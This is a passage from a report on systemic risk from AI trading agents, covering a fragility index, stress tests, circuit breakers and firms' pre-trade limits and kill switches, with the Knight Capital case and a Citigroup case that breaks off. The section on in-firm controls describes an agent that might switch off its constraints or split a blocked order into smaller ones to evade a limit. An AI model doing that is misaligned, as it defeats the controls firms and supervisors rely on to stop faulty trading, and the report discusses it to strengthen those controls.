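Dealers' behaviour mattered even more. Kohli let dealers retreat during stress, so that a given day's trades could move prices up to twice as far as usual, and tail liquidation rose to 2.47%. When prices could move up to three times as far, one of the three simulated markets collapsed. Nobody can measure in advance how far dealers will retreat in the next crisis, so an authority should not treat a simulated fall of 2% as a forecast. It can put more trust in a comparison, such as whether staggering the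 agents' sales makes the fall smaller, if the result holds across many assumptions.

### A fragility index from market totals

A supervisor could also look for warning signs in actual trading, without simulating every firm. Kohli proposes a fragility index for this purpose:

fragility index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √s / (1 − κ)

| Input | What it measures | Where a supervisor would get it |
|---|---|---|
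| s | How much the agents' combined net trading swings from day to day (its standard deviation), as a share of the market's daily volume | Totals from trading and advice platforms |
| σ | Daily volatility of the market index | Public prices |
| Y | How strongly trades move prices | Estimates from brokers' or supervisors' trading data |
| κ | Loop gain | Two regressions on the agents' total trades and the index |

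One regression estimates how much the agents sell after the index falls, and the other estimates how far the index falls on days when they sell. Multiplying the two gives the loop gain. If the agents sell 5% of a day's volume after a 1% fall, and sales of that size push the index down another 0.05%, the loop gain is 0.05.

Suppose that the agents' net trading typically swings by 4% of daily volume, the market moves by about 1% a day, and Y is 1. The index is then 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 / 0.95, or about 21. If volatility triples, the index triples to 63. If the swings in the agents' trading become four times as large, the index only doubles, because the formula uses their square root. Kohli converts the index into a predicted loss with a line fitted to simulated data, in which tail liquidation roughly doubles when the index doubles.

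#### The forecasting test

Kohli tested the index on the same 240 simulated markets used for provider concentration, fitting the forecasting line on 160 and testing it on the other 80. The table compares the index with other measures a supervisor might use (an R² of 1 would be a perfect forecast).

| Measure | R² on the 80 held-out markets |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 |
| Fragility index without loop gain | 0.56 |
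| Swings in the agents' total trading | 0.35 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Similarity of the agents' views | 0.12 |
| Correlation between the agents' trades | 0.01 |
| Provider concentration | −0.01 |

The index did much better than measures that a supervisor might find easier to collect. Its forecasts still missed by 0.39 percentage points on average, compared with a median tail liquidation of 0.87%. They are accurate enough to tell a fragile market from a safe one, but too rough to set a precise limit.

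Loop gain did not improve the forecast because it stayed small in these markets. It could matter a great deal in a market close to a runaway fall, but the test provides no evidence of how well a supervisor could measure it there.

The main weakness of the test is that the simulated markets obey the same square-root law of price impact that Kohli built into the index's formula, so the index ought to do well in them. Real markets may not follow that law, and large-scale data on trading by agents do not yet exist, so Kohli recommends re-estimating the link between the index and losses once such data exist. The index also covers only market-wide falls. In the six-fund case, it could stay low while the retailer's bonds collapsed, unless the supervisor calculated a separate version for those bonds.

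Before running a joint stress test, someone has to decide which trades count as an AI agent's. Many firms use an AI forecast inside an ordinary execution program. If some firms report these trades as an agent's and others don't, the totals will not be comparable.

#### Adding up trades without revealing them

Platforms would be reluctant to share their clients' trades, but the index requires only totals. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, lets firms calculate a total without revealing their own figures.

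Suppose that platform A's clients are net sellers of £30 million of shares, B's are net sellers of £50 million, and C's are net buyers of £20 million. Each pair of platforms secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 412 for A and B, 105 for A and C, and 230 for B and C, the platforms could send the supervisor these figures:

- A sends 30 + 412 + 105 = 547.
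- B sends 50 − 412 + 230 = −132.
- C sends −20 − 105 − 230 = −355.

None of these figures means anything alone, but adding them together cancels out the random numbers and leaves 60, the true net sales in millions of pounds. Real systems use much larger random numbers and still work if a platform drops out halfway.

A total can reveal a client's trade to someone who knows all the other trades. In Kohli's scheme, platforms therefore cap how much any one client can contribute to the total, and the published figure includes enough random noise to hide that contribution. The noise does not have to grow with the number of clients, so it matters less as more join.

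The same method can measure the effective number of decision-makers. Each platform first rescales its clients' trades so that every client's typical trade size is 1. If 100 clients trade independently, the square of their summed trades is 100 on average, and if they all trade identically, it is 10,000. Dividing 100² by the actual average gives the effective number. A correlation of 0.3 between clients produces an average of 3,070, so the 100 clients count as about 3.3 independent ones, which matches the earlier formula.

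With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting that Kohli tested, the noise caused a median error of 0.2% in this number. With 10 million clients, the error was 0.002%. The method would not work for six funds, because noise large enough to hide one of them would also obscure the total.

Kohli assumes that the platforms run the system correctly and does not examine what happens if some of them collude with whoever collects the totals. The secrecy also makes a false figure harder to spot. A national supervisor that can already demand firms' trading records may prefer to use those, in which case secure aggregation would be most useful across borders or for a body without such powers.

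### The UK dispute over AI stress tests

In its report on AI in financial services, the House of Commons Treasury Committee described the Bank of England's approach as "wait and see" and said the Bank and the FCA must conduct AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks.

Breeden replied for the Bank on 1 April 2026, rejecting the criticism. She agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. The Bank was instead developing scenarios of how AI could affect the economy and markets, to inform its wider stress testing. It was also adding AI to cyber and operational tests, and working with other countries' authorities on simulations of herding. The committee welcomed this as "grasping the nettle to some extent", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

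The Bank grew more concerned over the following months, though mostly about cyberattacks. On 14 July, its governor, Andrew Bailey, told the Treasury Committee that frontier AI (the most capable models) had increased the risks to financial stability since January (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

By October, the Bank was considering AI-related turmoil as the subject of its next system-wide exercise, according to a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources and carried by Claims Journal as *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The Bank had not decided and could still choose another topic. Its current exercise, on private markets, is due to finish in 2027 and uses a scenario that includes a fall in the valuations of AI companies.

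The Bank has made firmer plans for cyber risk. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported that the 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a frontier AI scenario. The test will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to disruption and restore services. An industry group simulated disruption at a global cloud provider in October, and the authorities planned a December exercise on coordinating their response to several AI-related cyber incidents at once.

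People can call any of these an AI stress test, but they test for different problems.

| | Fall in AI valuations | Cyber and operational test | Test of trading behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Shares and loans linked to AI companies lose value | An attack or a failed provider disrupts services | Agents that work as intended all react in the same way |
| What to measure | Losses and the supply of credit | Length of the disruption and time to restore services | Orders and prices, round by round |
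| What failure looks like | Companies cannot borrow | Payments or trades stop for too long | Sellers overwhelm buyers |
| UK status in late 2026 | Part of the private markets exercise | Planned for 2027 | Simulation research only; no test of firms scheduled |

Neither the private markets exercise nor the 2027 cyber test would show whether firms' agents herd. An agent could stay online and keep client data safe throughout a cyber test, but still sell everything it holds the next time markets fall.

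The Bank arguably has little to test so far, because very few UK firms let agents act largely on their own. But Breeden has said that the use of agents in trading could change quickly, and the first system-wide exercise took 17 months from launch to final report. If the next one started when the private markets exercise ends in 2027, and took as long, it would report in 2028 or 2029. In the meantime, the Bank could learn something with little extra work by asking firms in its existing exercises which of their planned sales an automated system would start, and which model and risk software that system uses.

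Cyber tests and trading tests also overlap. Suppose agents at 20 firms normally buy bonds when prices dip, and all of them lose their shared model at once. A cyber test would record how long it took to restore the agents. To find out how far prices would fall without those buyers, the authority would also have to include the outage in a market simulation.

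## Trading halts across a market

Since stress tests cannot cover every possible crisis, markets also rely on trading halts, which take effect whatever the cause. US exchanges have had rules for halting the whole share market since 1988, but they halted it on only five days between then and the end of 2020. There is therefore little evidence from real markets about how well these halts work, and none from markets in which many AI agents traded.

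### How a US market-wide halt works

The US halt depends on how the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, compares with its closing level on the previous day. These are the next day's levels if the index closed at 6,000.

| Level | Fall from the previous close | Index reaches | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 2 | 13% | 5,220 | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
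| 3 | 20% | 4,800 | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Suppose the index reaches 5,580 at 11:00 a.m. A computer that receives the index once a second detects the breach and alerts the exchanges, which stop trading in every share. In 2020 this covered more than 9,000 shares and funds, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms. Options exchanges also stop trading, as does CME, the main exchange for index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date.

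During the pause, traders can cancel old orders and send new ones, but nothing trades. Index futures reopen after ten minutes, which gives share traders a current futures price five minutes before their own market restarts. From 11:15, each share's listing exchange holds a reopening auction that fills the waiting orders at a single price.

Suppose sellers offer 100,000 shares of one company at any price. Buyers want 40,000 shares at up to $95, another 35,000 at up to $93 and another 50,000 at up to $90. In the auction, all 100,000 sell at $90, the highest price at which buyers will take that many. In ordinary trading, the first sellers would have received $95 and the last $90, and other systems could have reacted to each drop in price.

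Some auctions take longer. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains that the exchange's market makers can run a difficult auction by hand. On two of its sister exchanges, the system allows only prices within a set range. If no price in that range works, the system widens the range and tries again five minutes later.

Levels 1 and 2 can each stop the market only once a day. If the index recovered after 11:15 and then fell below 5,580 again, trading would continue until the index reached 5,220, about 6.5% lower. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20% level can stop the market.

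### Limits on individual shares

US exchanges use price bands, known as limit up-limit down, for cases where one company's price collapses on its own and an index-wide halt does not help. The bands surround each share's average price over the previous five minutes, and for the largest companies they are normally 5% either way. If the average is $25, nobody can trade below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Most smaller companies have a 10% band, and shares priced between $0.75 and $3 have a 20% band.

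Prices reached the edge of a band 97,195 times in 2025, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). Trading paused in 10,763 of these cases, or about 43 per trading day, up from 8,787 pauses in 2024. In the rest, somebody traded with the order at the edge of the band or its owner cancelled it within 15 seconds.

Because the bands follow the price, sudden jumps trigger a pause but steady declines do not. A share that lost 4% every five minutes could fall by almost 40% in an hour without a pause.

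The US bands have applied only during the day, but some exchanges are moving to 23-hour trading. *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), from the SEC, the US markets regulator, adds bands between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., expected to start on 6 December 2026. These bands are 20% wide and do not trigger automatic pauses. An exchange can still choose to halt one of its listed shares, which then stays closed for the rest of the night. An AI agent trading at 3 a.m. will therefore face much looser limits than at noon, and fewer people will be there to notice a mistake.

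#### Volatility interruptions in Europe

Article 48 of the EU's MiFID II directive requires each exchange to be able to halt or constrain trading after a significant price move in a short period. Exchanges set their own limits, taking into account how easily each type of asset trades, and report them to their national regulator, so the EU has no common threshold like the S&P 500's 7%. When an important market for a share halts, regulators must consider whether other venues should stop trading it too.

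European exchanges typically use volatility interruptions. If the price of the next trade would fall outside a set range, the exchange switches that share from continuous trading to an auction lasting a few minutes. Many exchanges use two ranges, a narrow one around the last trade price and a wider one around the last auction price. The wider range can catch the steady decline that the US bands miss, because its centre does not move with every trade. Markets Media reported that in April 2025 ESMA sent the European Commission draft standards meant to streamline how venues set their circuit breakers and what they disclose.

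### Why a pause might help

The traditional argument for a halt is that it gives brokers time to reach their clients, obtain instructions and collect margin, as *Critical Market Crashes* explains. It also gives a firm time to discover that its sell order was a thousand times too large. However, fifteen minutes is rather short for moving cash between banks. The original 1988 rules stopped trading for one or two hours, which would have been more useful to a fund facing a margin call.

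Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein offered a deeper reason for halts in a 1991 paper on market crashes. In their theory, buyers stay away because they cannot tell what price they will pay. An investor who thinks a share is worth $90 might see it quoted at $85, but thousands of orders are already waiting and the trade could go through at almost any price. Many such investors hold back, so the price falls further. A halt lets them see how many shares are for sale and commit their money in an auction.

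Investors today can limit this risk by setting a maximum price with each order. They still do not know why everybody else is selling, and a pause gives them time to find out. In the example of the six bond funds, an investor could use the pause to read the retailer's statement and decide that the bonds had become cheap.

### Why a pause might backfire

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to attract the price. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in 1994 how it could arise among investors who have to sell for reasons of their own. Suppose a fund needs to sell £20 million of shares and would prefer to sell half now and half in an hour. If it fears that the market will be closed by then, it sells everything now, when there are fewer buyers. Other funds do the same, and their combined sales may push the price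 down far enough to trigger the halt.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that halts can have this effect even in a market with no panic and no hidden information. In Chen, Petukhov and Wang's 2017 draft, there are two investors, an optimist and a pessimist, and the optimist has borrowed to buy more shares. The optimist can bear the risk while the market is open, because they can sell as losses mount. Once a halt closes the market, they can no longer sell and might lose everything, so they repay the debt before the halt by selling shares to the pessimist, who pays only what he thinks they are worth.

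In an invented example, the optimist values the shares at 100 and has 90% of the wealth, while the pessimist values them at 80. If the market stays open, the price is about 98, close to the wealth-weighted average of their valuations. If the market is about to close, the price is 80. If each investor had half the wealth, the open-market price would be about 90, so the halt would make less difference. Halts therefore distort prices most when pessimists are few, which surprised the economists.

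The 2017 model probably exaggerates the effect of a 15-minute pause, because its market stays closed until the end of the day. The researchers also looked for the effect in S&P 500 futures trades from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market approached the nearest threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and further falls became more likely. This fits the theory, but it is hard to separate from the volatility that would follow bad news even if no halt existed.

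A halt can also push trading elsewhere. In March 2020, CME manually stopped trading in its futures about a minute after each halt in shares began, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. A fund that cannot sell US shares may sell foreign shares or bonds instead, which spreads the fall to markets that had no problem of their own.

### Four tests in real markets

#### The flash crash of May 2010

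On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its low, at about 2:45 p.m. The rules at the time required a 10% fall to halt trading, and after 2:30 p.m. even a 10% fall would not have triggered a halt. Trading therefore continued, and a few shares sold for one cent.

After S&P 500 futures dropped rapidly by 5%, CME's system automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. Buyers returned, and when trading resumed the price stabilised and then began to rise. This is the best-known success of a trading halt, and it suggests that a very short pause can be enough when most traders are computers. But it is a single event, and nobody knows whether buyers would have returned in those five seconds without the pause.

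The pause also did little for individual shares, many of which reached their lowest prices after the futures had started to recover. US exchanges responded by introducing the price bands and lowering the first market-wide threshold from 10% to 7%.

#### August 2015

The price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when bad news from China pushed the S&P 500 down by about 5% within minutes of the opening. The fall was too small to trigger a market-wide halt, but SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses triggered by the bands in 471 shares and funds. That is about 30 times the daily average for 2025.

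Many of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and can be bought and sold like shares. Normally, if a fund's price falls below the value of its basket, traders buy the fund and sell the shares, which closes the gap. That morning they could not do this reliably, because some of the shares had not started trading and trading in others had paused. Some funds briefly fell by more than 30%, although the shares they held had fallen much less.

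The episode shows that pausing trading in one security can remove the information traders need to price another. The market still might not have done better without pauses, since late openings and a shortage of buyers also distorted prices. Exchanges later adopted auctions that widen their price range step by step. The MWCB Working Group found that, after the halts of March 2020, funds with this type of auction were less likely to pause again soon after reopening.

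#### China's four days in January 2016

China introduced a market-wide halt on 4 January 2016, with thresholds much closer together than the American ones. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day, the second seven minutes after trading resumed. It reached both again on 7 January, in a session that lasted 30 minutes, and the regulator suspended the rule that day.

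The seven minutes look like an example of the magnet effect. After the first halt, investors knew that another 2% fall would lock them in until the next day, so they had a strong reason to sell at once. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. There is also some evidence from individual shares, which have their own daily price limits in China. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of these shares that hit their upper limits during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits grew six-fold as the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt.

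However, investors had other reasons to sell that week, including weak economic data and a falling currency. Research on China's ordinary price limits is mixed. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) argues that trading calms as a share's price nears its limit. The four days are therefore strong evidence against a 5% threshold followed so closely by a full closure in a volatile market dominated by individual investors, but much weaker evidence against halts in general.

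Something similar had already happened in the United States on 27 October 1997. A 4.5% fall triggered a half-hour trading halt. When trading resumed, prices fell again, and a second halt closed the market 24 minutes later. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were too low.

#### March 2020

The American halt in its current form was first used in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 reached the 7% level on four days within two weeks. The table gives the index's falls from the previous day's close.

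| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The market fell further after every halt, but the decline never reached 13%. All the shares in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quoted prices soon stopped moving so rapidly. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, its members had designed or used the system they were judging, and they had no similar days without a halt for comparison.

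Independent comparisons found more mixed results. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, as Greenwald and Stein would have predicted. Hui Chen of MIT, who co-wrote the *Dark Side* research, told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of malfunctioning as it neared the thresholds, and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts.

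The evidence on the magnet effect also conflicts. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, according to a WFE press release. The MWCB Working Group pointed out that the index fell by 6.07% on 11 March without going on to 7%. That is only one case, and most of the halts were poor tests of the theory. On the first three days with halts, futures had hit their overnight limit before the market opened, and on 16 March shares traded for only one second before the halt. 18 March was the only day when traders had a couple of hours to watch the index approach the threshold.

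The single-share bands stopped trading much more often than the market-wide halt did. More than 28% of the shares listed on the two main US exchanges were paused at least once in March, compared with 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

### What AI agents would change

Trading programs already send orders far faster than a language model can read a sentence. AI mainly speeds up the slower steps that people used to do, such as interpreting an announcement and deciding to leave a market. In the six-fund case, human managers might have taken a day to reach the same decision, and the sales would have been more spread out. The director of the UK's Systemic Risk Centre told Moore, in *AI Trading Risks "Swift and Vicious" Crises*, that such crises could move too fast for central banks that lack the latest technology. Halts partly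 solve this problem because they stop the market without waiting for an official to decide. Any step that still relies on a phone call, like CME's in 2020, becomes a greater weakness as these decisions speed up.

#### Agents that see the threshold coming

The investors in Chen and colleagues' model calculate exactly what a halt would cost them. Few human traders do this during a crash, but an AI agent could do it every second. Suppose the index is down 6% and an agent holds shares. Selling now would cost 0.5% of their value. If a halt comes first, the agent expects to lose another 3% before it can sell. It should therefore sell now if the chance of a halt is above one in six, because a sixth of 3% is 0.5%.

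At first, only the agents with the most pessimistic forecasts sell. Their sales push the index closer to a 7% fall, which makes a halt more likely, and soon the other agents also put the chance of a halt above one in six. If all the agents use the same foundation model, they may reach that estimate at the same time. Agents may therefore not hold back as traders did in March 2020.

The US market has halted so rarely that agents have little data from which to learn this behaviour by trial and error. They would more likely learn it in a simulated market or work it out from the published rules. A firm could stress test for it by simulating the same market fall with and without a halt at 7%, and comparing how much the agent sells while the market is down between 5% and 7%.

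Changing the trigger might weaken the incentive. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents a theory in which a halt triggered by volatility has a smaller magnet effect than one triggered by price. *Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023) models a halt that starts when too few orders remain in the market. Such a halt would often stop trading at about the same time as a price band, since prices jump when orders are scarce. Agents could also learn to anticipate these triggers, although predicting when other traders will withdraw their orders is harder than seeing that an index is 1% from its limit.

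#### Restarting with the same mistake

A halt works best when something changes before trading resumes. If a false story caused the fall, the news agency might withdraw it within 15 minutes, and agents that read the correction would cancel their sales. If the agents misread a true story, the agency has nothing to correct. The agents still have the same model and inputs, so they send the same sell orders to the reopening auction.

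*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates faulty orders that arrive during a fixed period, which continues to run while trading is halted. The halt therefore leaves the fault less time to do damage. A fixed period is realistic for a typing error or a short-lived software fault, but a misreading by a foundation model could last until the supplier changes the model or the firm stops using it.

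Even then, a halt may attract buyers who use different models or none, and the auction gives them time to see how much is for sale. The halt would help more if firms used it to check their agents' inputs before restarting them, which depends on their internal stop controls. Otherwise the halt mostly delays the fall, as it did in China.

### Markets without a common halt

Government bonds and currencies, like corporate bonds, have no central exchange that could pause the whole market, and they often trade in several countries. A futures exchange can halt trading in its own contracts, but the underlying bonds or currencies keep trading.

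Halting one market while a related one keeps trading may do harm. On 7 October 2016, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar within minutes during early trading in Asia, and CME's automatic controls paused sterling futures. Some currency dealers relied on the futures price to set their quotes. Central bankers concluded in a report for the BIS that the pause may have encouraged these dealers to withdraw, making the fall worse. If many AI agents used one futures price as an input, a pause in that market could lead them all to stop buying at once.

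Crypto markets have the same weakness and operate around the clock, including weekends. An exchange can stop its own trading, but its customers can sell the same coins elsewhere, and lending programs may keep selling borrowers' collateral automatically.

Even shares have less protection outside normal hours. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* calls for US share and futures markets to coordinate their halts before the opening as well, so that prices of closely related products do not drift apart. Optiver is a trading firm that would benefit from smoother markets, but March 2020 supports its point, since most of that month's selling pressure built up overnight.

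### A halt for faulty AI models

In her June speech, Breeden suggested exploring a guardrail that would limit or stop trading across a market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She compared it to circuit breakers and kill switches, and mentioned it as a possible subject for Project Logos. The Bank has not proposed a rule, a threshold or a way to detect a faulty model.

A trading halt meant to guard against correlated AI behaviour could stop everybody or only AI systems. Stopping everybody would be simpler, but it would add little in a crash of the whole US share market, where trading already halts after a 7% fall, whatever the cause. It could be more useful in markets that existing halts do not cover, such as bonds, or in an episode like August 2007, when one group of funds lost heavily while the share index rose. Stopping only AI systems would leave other investors free to trade,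 but it would require knowing which orders came from AI.

#### Identifying AI orders

EU law provides a starting point in Article 48, which requires exchanges to be able to identify which orders were generated by algorithms, which algorithm generated each one and who was responsible. Firms flag their orders with this information, and regulators can ask to see it.

The flags do not record whether an algorithm uses AI, or which foundation model it uses. An exchange might see that algorithm 12 at one bank and algorithm 85 at a fund are both selling, without knowing that both depend on model X. To find out, a regulator would need a register that links each algorithm to its models and their current versions. Firms would have to update it after every change, but many do not know which models their vendors use.

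Any definition of an AI order would also leave borderline cases, such as execution programs that merely use an AI forecast, which are also hard to classify in joint stress tests. An order that a trader types in by hand on an AI tool's recommendation would probably not be flagged. If regulators stopped only flagged orders, firms would have a reason to keep a person in the process just to submit orders by hand.

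#### Objections

Even perfect labels would not show that AI caused the fall. If most orders come from AI systems, most sales in any crash will come from them too, including when the news justifies selling. US regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the 2010 flash crash, and economists still argue about it. Requiring proof of a faulty model would therefore delay a halt far too long, but a halt triggered by suspicion would sometimes stop systems that were right to sell.

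Halting only AI systems would also stop any that were buying, which could make prices fall faster. A less drastic rule would cap only the AI systems' combined sales, but it would still require reliable labels to identify AI orders.

Some would say the idea is premature. Jonathan Hall told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Although the Bank has become more worried since, highly autonomous agents are still rare. But new safeguards take time to build. The SEC took two years after the 2010 crash to approve the price bands, even though there was no dispute about what a share price was.

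As a more modest first step, authorities could keep using the existing price thresholds to halt the market, since these apply whatever the cause, and use information about models to help decide how to restart it. If a register showed during the pause that 60% of the sell orders came from systems built on model X, exchanges could ask the firms and the supplier to check for a fault before the reopening auction. Fifteen minutes would often be too short for a full answer, but it might be enough to discover that the supplier had released a new version that morning.

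## Limits and stop controls inside a firm

A market-wide halt gives a firm a few minutes to find out whether its own agent is at fault, but the firm still needs a way to switch that agent off. It is better to block bad orders before they reach the market, so trading firms use software to check every order against limits, and they keep a kill switch in case the limits fail. These controls are older than AI agents, and the best evidence on how they fail comes from Knight Capital in 2012, where the cause was old code, and Citigroup in 2022, where it was a typing error.

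### One order's path to the exchange

Suppose an AI agent at a trading firm decides to sell 200,000 shares in a retailer at £5 each, an order worth £1 million. The agent sends the order to separate software, which runs several checks in a fraction of a second before passing it to the exchange. The limits in this example are invented.

The software first checks the order against a list of the shares and markets the agent may trade, and blocks it if the agent has confused the retailer with a company that is not on the list. It then applies a price collar, which rejects orders too far from the current price. If the current price is £5 and the collar is 3% either way, the agent can place orders between £4.85 and £5.15, so the collar would reject an order in which a misplaced decimal point had turned £5 into 50p.

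The software limits an order to £2 million in value and 300,000 shares. It needs a correct share price to work out the value, so the share limit provides a check that still works if the price is wrong. The software also limits the agent to 50 messages a second, because a program stuck in a loop can send thousands of small orders that each pass the size checks. An execution throttle switches a strategy off after a set number of repetitions, and it stays off until a named member of staff turns it back on.

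Suppose a position limit allows an AI agent to sell £10 million of shares a day. The agent has sold £8 million, has another £1.5 million of sell orders waiting at the exchange, and now submits an order to sell £1 million more. If the software counted only completed sales, it would accept the new order, and the day's total could reach £10.5 million. The software should therefore count waiting orders as if they had already traded, and reject the new order.

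Those checks all happen before an order reaches the market, whereas a loss limit takes effect only after trades have lost money. If the limit is £500,000, the firm has already lost that much when the software blocks further orders. Comparisons of the firm's records with the exchange's, alerts and the kill switch also come afterwards. The kill switch cancels the agent's outstanding orders and blocks new ones, but it cannot undo completed trades, so the firm keeps whatever position it has at that moment.

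The agent must not be able to change or switch off any of these controls, because, as Reed and colleagues warn, it might break free of constraints that keep it from reaching its goal. An agent can also get around a limit without changing it. If the software rejects a £3 million order as too large, the agent may send three orders of £1 million instead. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, warns against traders splitting blocked orders in this way. The main defence is to limit the total sold over a period.

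### What the US and EU rules require

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) applies to brokers and dealers with access to an exchange or a similar trading system. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets standards for firms that trade by algorithm.

| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU standards |
|---|---|---|
| Single orders | Reject orders outside set price or size limits, and apparent duplicates | Price collars, limits on order value, volume and messages, and execution throttles |
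| Total exposure | Reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit | Block orders that could breach the firm's own risk limits |
| Monitoring | Send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades | Monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Cancelling orders | No explicit duty to be able to cancel everything | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue |
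| Yearly check | Review, with the chief executive's certification | Self-assessment and stress test, with senior management's approval |

The EU standards on cancelling orders also require a firm to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. Without that information, the firm could stop one faulty agent only by cancelling everyone's orders.

A fund usually reaches the exchange through a broker, so its agent's orders may pass through two sets of limits. Under the US rule, the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits, so a client cannot loosen them. The EU standards also require brokers to apply their own controls to clients who send orders through their systems. Both regimes govern access to trading venues, so a bond sale that an agent negotiates privately with a dealer may fall outside them.

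ESMA's briefing of 26 February 2026 clarifies how the existing standards apply to AI, but it is not binding and does not change them. If an algorithm chooses an order's price, size or timing, the order counts as algorithmic trading even if a person approves it. Firms must use hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, which have a lower threshold and give a warning that a trader can dismiss. For an AI agent, a soft block makes sense only if a person, not the agent, can dismiss it, since otherwise the agent could approve its own exceptions. A firm that rents an algorithm should also be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

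The United States has done less. In July 2025 the SEC asked for comments on extending Rule 15c3-5's record-keeping requirements, with no new costs or deadlines, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025). In June 2026 two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), warned the SEC that agents trained on similar data could make correlated trades, and encouraged it to revisit the issues behind its 2023 proposal on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software.

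The UK also applies the algorithmic trading standards, but a sample of trading firms varied significantly in how well they complied, according to CMS's *FCA* (2026), a law firm's summary of a regulatory review.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. It lost more than $460 million in roughly 45 minutes because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier, as the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains.

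The old code split a customer's order into pieces and sent them out until a counter showed that the order was complete. Knight stopped using the code in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old code. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused the setting that had once activated the old code.

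On 1 August, starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing an error message that named the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers handled customers' orders correctly. The eighth had no working counter and kept sending orders for shares that the customers had already received.

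Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven good servers, which activated the old code there as well. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from only 212 customer orders, at a rate of nearly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

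Knight's most important missing control was a comparison between the orders entering its router and the orders leaving it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. The unwanted position built up in an account with a $2 million limit and grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so exceeding it did not stop the orders.

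Other controls were too loose or relied on staff to notice problems. A price cap allowed orders up to 9.5% away from the market price, and it did not cover orders received before the opening, which included all 212. Senior staff saw the position growing, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk accidentally traded on test data, but afterwards it fixed only the system involved.

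Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The fine was small compared with the trading loss, which ran at about $10 million a minute.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup had many more working controls, and they blocked or suspended most of a mistaken order. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. At 8:54 a.m. the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a $444 billion basket.

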